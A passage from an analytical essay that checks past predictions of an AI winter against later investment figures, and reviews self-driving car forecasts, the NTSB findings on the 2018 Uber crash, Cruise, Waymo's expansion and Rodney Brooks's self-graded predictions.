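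Piekniewski never said what would change his mind. He compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point. That gives an investor no reason to sell this year rather than in ten years. But a much larger network that performed much better would refute his claim about scaling, and GPT-3 did. He thought the winter was coming "perhaps sooner rather than later". Even if that means within five years, the forecast had failed by May 2023.

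### Other readings of the trend

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, made a narrower claim in December 2017. He wrote that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in the areas it had transformed, such as vision and speech. This was fair, because error rates there were already close to human ones. In 2018 he went further, tweeting that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014 and that progress was the slowest in five years. Piekniewski quoted the tweet with approval. It was badly timed, because BERT, a network that greatly improved Google's handling of language, and the first GPT both came out that year.

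Chollet then built a test that could provide evidence against his own view, which Piekniewski had not done. In his ARC puzzles, published in 2019, the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, which Chollet called a "surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do.

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large online archive. Mentions of neural networks had risen steeply since the early 2010s and were still rising in 2018, but the article suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. The idea came from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. He argued that a different technique had dominated each decade and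 that this pattern should continue in the 2020s.

The count does not support this. The archive's AI section began in 1993, so it covers less than half of the decades in the supposed pattern, and neural networks appear in that pattern twice. They have also dominated the 2020s so far. Even if another method had replaced them, money could have moved to the new method, as it did when machine learning replaced systems of hand-written rules.

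Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought the boom looked much like earlier ones. In 2019, conference organisers asked each speaker for a question that the audience could forecast, and Hanson asked whether DeepMind would lose 20% of its staff within a year. Some people took this as his prediction. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Another AI winter*, he objected that he had only proposed a relevant topic that anyone could check in a year. No such cut followed, but the question was a better test than anything Piekniewski offered.

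Peter McCluskey, an investor, wrote that post in reply to Hanson and first published it on his blog, Bayesian Investor, as *Another AI Winter* (2019). He thought companies reacted faster and somewhat more wisely than universities, so future busts would be shorter and milder. He considered the growth in computing power plainly unsustainable, which he thought almost guaranteed slower progress for a few years. Even so, he was willing to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019. For the next five years or so, he gave a 10% chance of a clear decline in AI, 40% of clearly no decline and 50% of an ambiguous result.

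He would have won the bet easily, though he was wrong about slower progress. He also admitted that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI confused him and fitted no pattern he knew. This reaction was more useful than that of Piekniewski, who repeated rumours that much of the money would return to Microsoft as computing fees and compared the rest to fuel for a furnace.

Others saw no winter coming. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, called his February 2020 lecture to the main American AI association "The Third AI Summer". *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 article from DeepLearning.AI, a teaching company that Andrew Ng founded, is much less gloomy than its title. It gave good reason for confidence, since AI was already earning significant revenue and research depended less than ever on governments. The article put venture investment in AI start-ups at $9.3 billion in 2018,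 the year of Piekniewski's essay, up more than 70% from the year before.

### Investment since 2017

The Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, has a broader measure of corporate investment that includes mergers and share sales. Its totals vary somewhat between editions but rise from roughly $50 billion in 2017 to about $360 billion in 2021. Investment then fell by about 30% in 2022 and again in 2023, to around $200 billion.

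That is a drop of about 44% from the peak, close to the 50% that Grunewald proposed as the threshold for a winter. It is the closest Piekniewski's forecast came to being right about funding. But the causes were different from the ones he gave. Interest rates had risen sharply, and investment in technology companies fell generally after the unusual boom of 2021. Public interest in AI rose, since ChatGPT appeared midway through the decline.

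Piekniewski's prediction would look more accurate under a looser definition of winter. Floridi (2020), in *AI and Its New Winter*, described a winter as a stage when business and the media "cool down", accept what AI can and cannot do, and invest more carefully. Venture investors did become more careful in 2022, but by spring 2023 hardly anyone in business or the media was cooling down about AI.

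Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, made a more modest forecast near the low point. He told MIT Technology Review (2023) that a full winter was unlikely, but that long-term research would probably lose funding while company researchers came under pressure to produce something that made money. Company researchers did come under that pressure, and Google merged its two main AI laboratories three months later.

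Corporate investment recovered to about $252 billion in 2024. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres for AI. When McCluskey wrote in 2019, data centres supplied 24% of the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that they supplied about 93% of the company's quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

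## Evidence from use: self-driving cars and Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Marcus had warned that disappointment over driverless cars could hurt the whole field, and Piekniewski expected it to. Cars were a reasonable place to look for signs of trouble. They were probably the most expensive attempt in 2018 to turn deep learning into a product, and they depended on it heavily, because a car has to recognise what its cameras and laser scanners pick up before it can plan a path. Companies had also promised particular products by particular years, so anyone could check whether they had delivered.

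Cars keep encountering situations unlike their training data, which is the difficulty that mattered most to Marcus. A photo classifier can be useful even if it is wrong one time in twenty, but American roads have about one death per 90 million miles driven, so even very rare situations matter. Brooks (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation of crashes in which one problem was an overturned double trailer, something the driving system had not seen in training.

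For the same reason, self-driving cars are a poor guide to other uses of deep learning. People will pay for a translation program or a chatbot that makes mistakes far more often than would be acceptable in a car.

### Promises and deadlines

Tesla did not make its planned coast-to-coast drive in 2017. That November, General Motors told investors that it would run driverless taxis in big cities in 2019, but it later postponed the launch. Brooks (2020) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that Daimler's chief executive was talking of a "reality check" in November 2019. Ford had promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system, and Argo closed.

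In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat any that were on the road at the end of that year, and there were none. By Brooks's count, 2024 was the eleventh year in a row that Musk had predicted full self-driving for the following year. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front of each. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that its taxis still had a human driver inside or in a car following them.

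Brooks keeps a slide of forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by March 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that eighteen of the twenty forecasts had come due and none had come true, even late. He does not count cars that need a person's advice as self-driving, so under a looser definition a few of the forecasts might have come true late. But Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, shows that most of the dates on the slide fell in 2021 or earlier. At the end of 2021, the only American driverless taxi service open to the public was in the suburbs of Phoenix.

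### The Uber crash

It is harder to say how much of the trouble was the fault of deep learning. The best-documented case is the crash that Piekniewski cited in his essay. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the car's software classified her:

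| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
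| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles an hour when it detected her, which left plenty of time to stop. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about two seconds before reaching her.

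The software predicted where an object was heading partly from its successive positions. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary while she was walking across the road. Uber had also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator until the delay ended. It then sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

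The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The board also blamed other factors, including Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

Deep learning was probably partly to blame. The changing labels look like a failure of learned perception on an unusual input, a person on foot with a bicycle in the middle of a block at night. Uber said it had added the one-second pause because it was worried about false alarms, which suggests that its engineers didn't trust the car's perception. But people wrote the rules that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and held back the brakes, and Uber didn't need a better way of learning to change them. After the crash, it changed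 the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake as hard as allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

The crash is therefore stronger evidence about Uber than about deep learning. It is also a problem for Marcus's proposed remedy, because explicit rules were a large part of the cause. In December 2020 Uber gave its self-driving division to another company, Aurora, along with $400 million.

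### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, got further than Uber and was carrying passengers in San Francisco by 2022. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise was not entirely open about the incident, and GM suspended the service. GM closed Cruise in December 2024, having spent $10 billion on it over nearly a decade. This was the sort of disappointment Marcus and Piekniewski had in mind, but it did not spread to the rest of AI, where investment was rising again.

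That left Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that if Waymo did not succeed within two years, the large-scale use of such cars would be dead for a decade or two. Waymo served three cities at the time. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts the number at 14 by September 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet, which add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco.

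Passengers took 1.53 million Waymo rides in California alone that September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars had no passenger for 48% of the miles they drove there that quarter, so it is less clear that the service can make money.

Waymo still has trouble with unusual roads. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). One passenger described a car driving through cones and speeding away from the police, in a post reprinted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to update their software and began returning to freeways at the end of July. A construction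 site can take almost any layout, so these failures are a good example of the weakness that Marcus described. Waymo lost about ten weeks of freeway driving, but its business kept growing.

### How much help the cars need

Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff, who can, for instance, tell a stuck car to go around a parked truck, but don't steer it. Brooks reported in January 2025 that the cars received help every one to two miles, and a year later that people believed it happened every few miles. Help that frequent would make the term "driverless" misleading.

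The regulator's data suggest that the cars need far less help than that. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff helped Waymo's cars in California during 161,824 stops, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles (about one every 200 miles). The two figures may not measure the same thing, because a count of stops could miss advice given to a moving car. Still, they differ by a factor of about a hundred, and Brooks's figure was hearsay.

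Brooks objects that remote staff reduce the savings from having no driver. At four stops per 100 rides, the cost looks small. If each stop took five minutes of someone's time, 100 rides would need 20 minutes of help, while human drivers would spend about a day driving them. Waymo also pays people to clean and charge the cars, and pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

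Brooks has a better argument about emergencies, when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sometimes send a request to a person to confirm that it is safe to cross at a dark signal, and staff could not keep up with the number of requests. Stationary cars blocked busy intersections, and Waymo suspended the service.

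### Brooks's forecasts and how he grades them

Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory who had built robots for decades, published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) on 1 January 2018. He thought people underestimated how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstrations. He gave dates for dozens of events in self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade his predictions every January until 2050, when he will be 95. Hardly any other forecaster in this period, optimist or pessimist, made such a demanding commitment.

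Brooks gives each forecast one or more of three labels. A forecast labeled NET 2032 ("no earlier than" 2032) is right if the event happens in 2032 or later, or never. One labeled BY 2027 is right if the event happens by then. NIML means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast favors pessimists because it is wrong only if the event comes too early. It scores the same whether the forecaster expects the technology in the named year or never. Brooks forecast that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, but nobody seemed to be working on one either, and he admitted that he was only "technically correct". He had expected self-driving cars to reach freeways through such lanes.

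In 2018, however, Brooks's "no earlier than" (NET) dates for cars were bold, because executives were promising the same things much sooner. He forecast taxi services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo passed ten in 2026. The forecast was close if we ignore his further condition that people would also drive the same cars themselves at other times. Forecasts with both a NET and a BY date are the hardest to get right, because the event can come too early or too late.

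### Two forecasts about robotaxis

**A driverless taxi in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, no earlier than 2032.** In January 2025, Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not mark himself wrong, because remote staff helped the cars. He also complained that Waymo did not stop exactly where he wanted and sometimes dropped him half a block from his house.

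In his defence, Brooks had objected to remote staff before Waymo succeeded. In January 2019 he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But by his own description Waymo's staff give advice and do not operate the controls, so Waymo arguably meets even that condition. His original note on the forecast set a standard based on what the passenger gets, describing the service as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do. By that standard he was wrong by about eight years, and a difference of half a block does not change that.

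In 2018, Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxed his definition to include services with remote staff. He still marked the forecast right, eighteen months early, because he did not think Waymo would expand from ten cities to fifty in 2027.

He is very probably right. Waymo expanded faster than he expected and was in 14 cities by September, but it would have to more than triple that number to reach 50 by the end of 2027. Counting each large suburb separately would raise the total somewhat (Chandler, outside Phoenix, was itself the 84th largest city in the country), but it would still be far below 50.

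| Forecast | If remote advice disqualifies a service | If remote advice is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of pick-up point in one city, NET 2032 | Still open | Wrong by about eight years |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, NET 2028 | Almost certainly right | Very probably right |

Brooks avoids a clear miss by using the strict definition for the first forecast and the loose one for the second. He could concede the loose definition for the second without hurting his record, because that forecast would be right under either one. If he applied the loose definition to both, he would have one bad miss and one good forecast. This seems fairer and fits the evidence that driverless taxis arrived sooner than he expected but are spreading slowly.

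### Two forecasts about deep learning

Brooks predicted that by 2020 "the popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over." In January 2020 he thought that reporters were close to saying this but had not quite done so. A year later he marked the forecast right, citing an article in The Economist about AI's limitations and saying that some outlets now accepted that deep learning had been "oversold". Calling deep learning oversold is not the same as saying its era is over. But he could have cited MIT Technology Review's 2019 count of research papers, which did suggest that the era might soon end, so his forecast was narrowly right.

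Brooks had predicted only that the press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over, and those stories were wrong. In the scorecard where he marked this prediction correct, he dismissed GPT-3 as a "ouija board" whose rants would keep it out of "any serious product". Six months later GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant that was built on a descendant of GPT-3 and soon became a serious product.

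In 2018, Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. In January 2021, after GPT-3, he saw no real candidates. In early 2023 he thought it might be neurosymbolic AI. A year later he decided that it was clearly LLMs and marked the forecast correct. ChatGPT had become famous in 2023, within the predicted period, and Google researchers had published the transformer design in 2017, which fits his claim about existing papers.

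The obvious objection is that LLMs are deep learning models. They are trained with back-propagation, as AlexNet was, and Brooks himself writes that they are "built on top of these sorts of networks with many more layers". If LLMs count as going beyond deep learning, almost any large improvement in deep learning would too.

The best defence of Brooks is that he was forecasting a change in what excited the field. In 2018, people mostly associated "deep learning" with game-playing programs and image classifiers that needed labelled photographs. LLMs train on unlabelled text, and one model can do thousands of tasks from written instructions. Researchers, investors and the public treated them as something new. In his January 2022 scorecard, Brooks described the next big thing as whatever would replace deep learning as the hot topic, two years before he needed that interpretation to count his prediction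 as correct.

This reply works for the date, which he got right when few people were trying to predict such a thing, but not for the words "beyond deep learning", because the method stayed and its uses changed. The distinction matters for a forecast of a winter because someone who sold shares in deep learning companies in 2018 to wait for a successor to the method would have missed the boom in LLMs.

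### A robot that delivers to the door

Brooks was too optimistic about some robots. In 2018 he forecast one that could carry a package the last ten yards from a vehicle into a house and put it down inside the front door. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025 and regular use no earlier than 2028. A nine-year-old can do this with a light package, even with unfamiliar stairs and doors. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had demonstrated such a robot and that he no longer expected any to be in use this decade. The food-delivery robots on some pavements still need people to load them, unload them and take over remotely.

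In 2018 Brooks hoped that someone would have demonstrated such a robot by now. But in mid-2026 he marked his forecast of "no earlier than 2028" correct, eighteen months early, as his own rules allowed.
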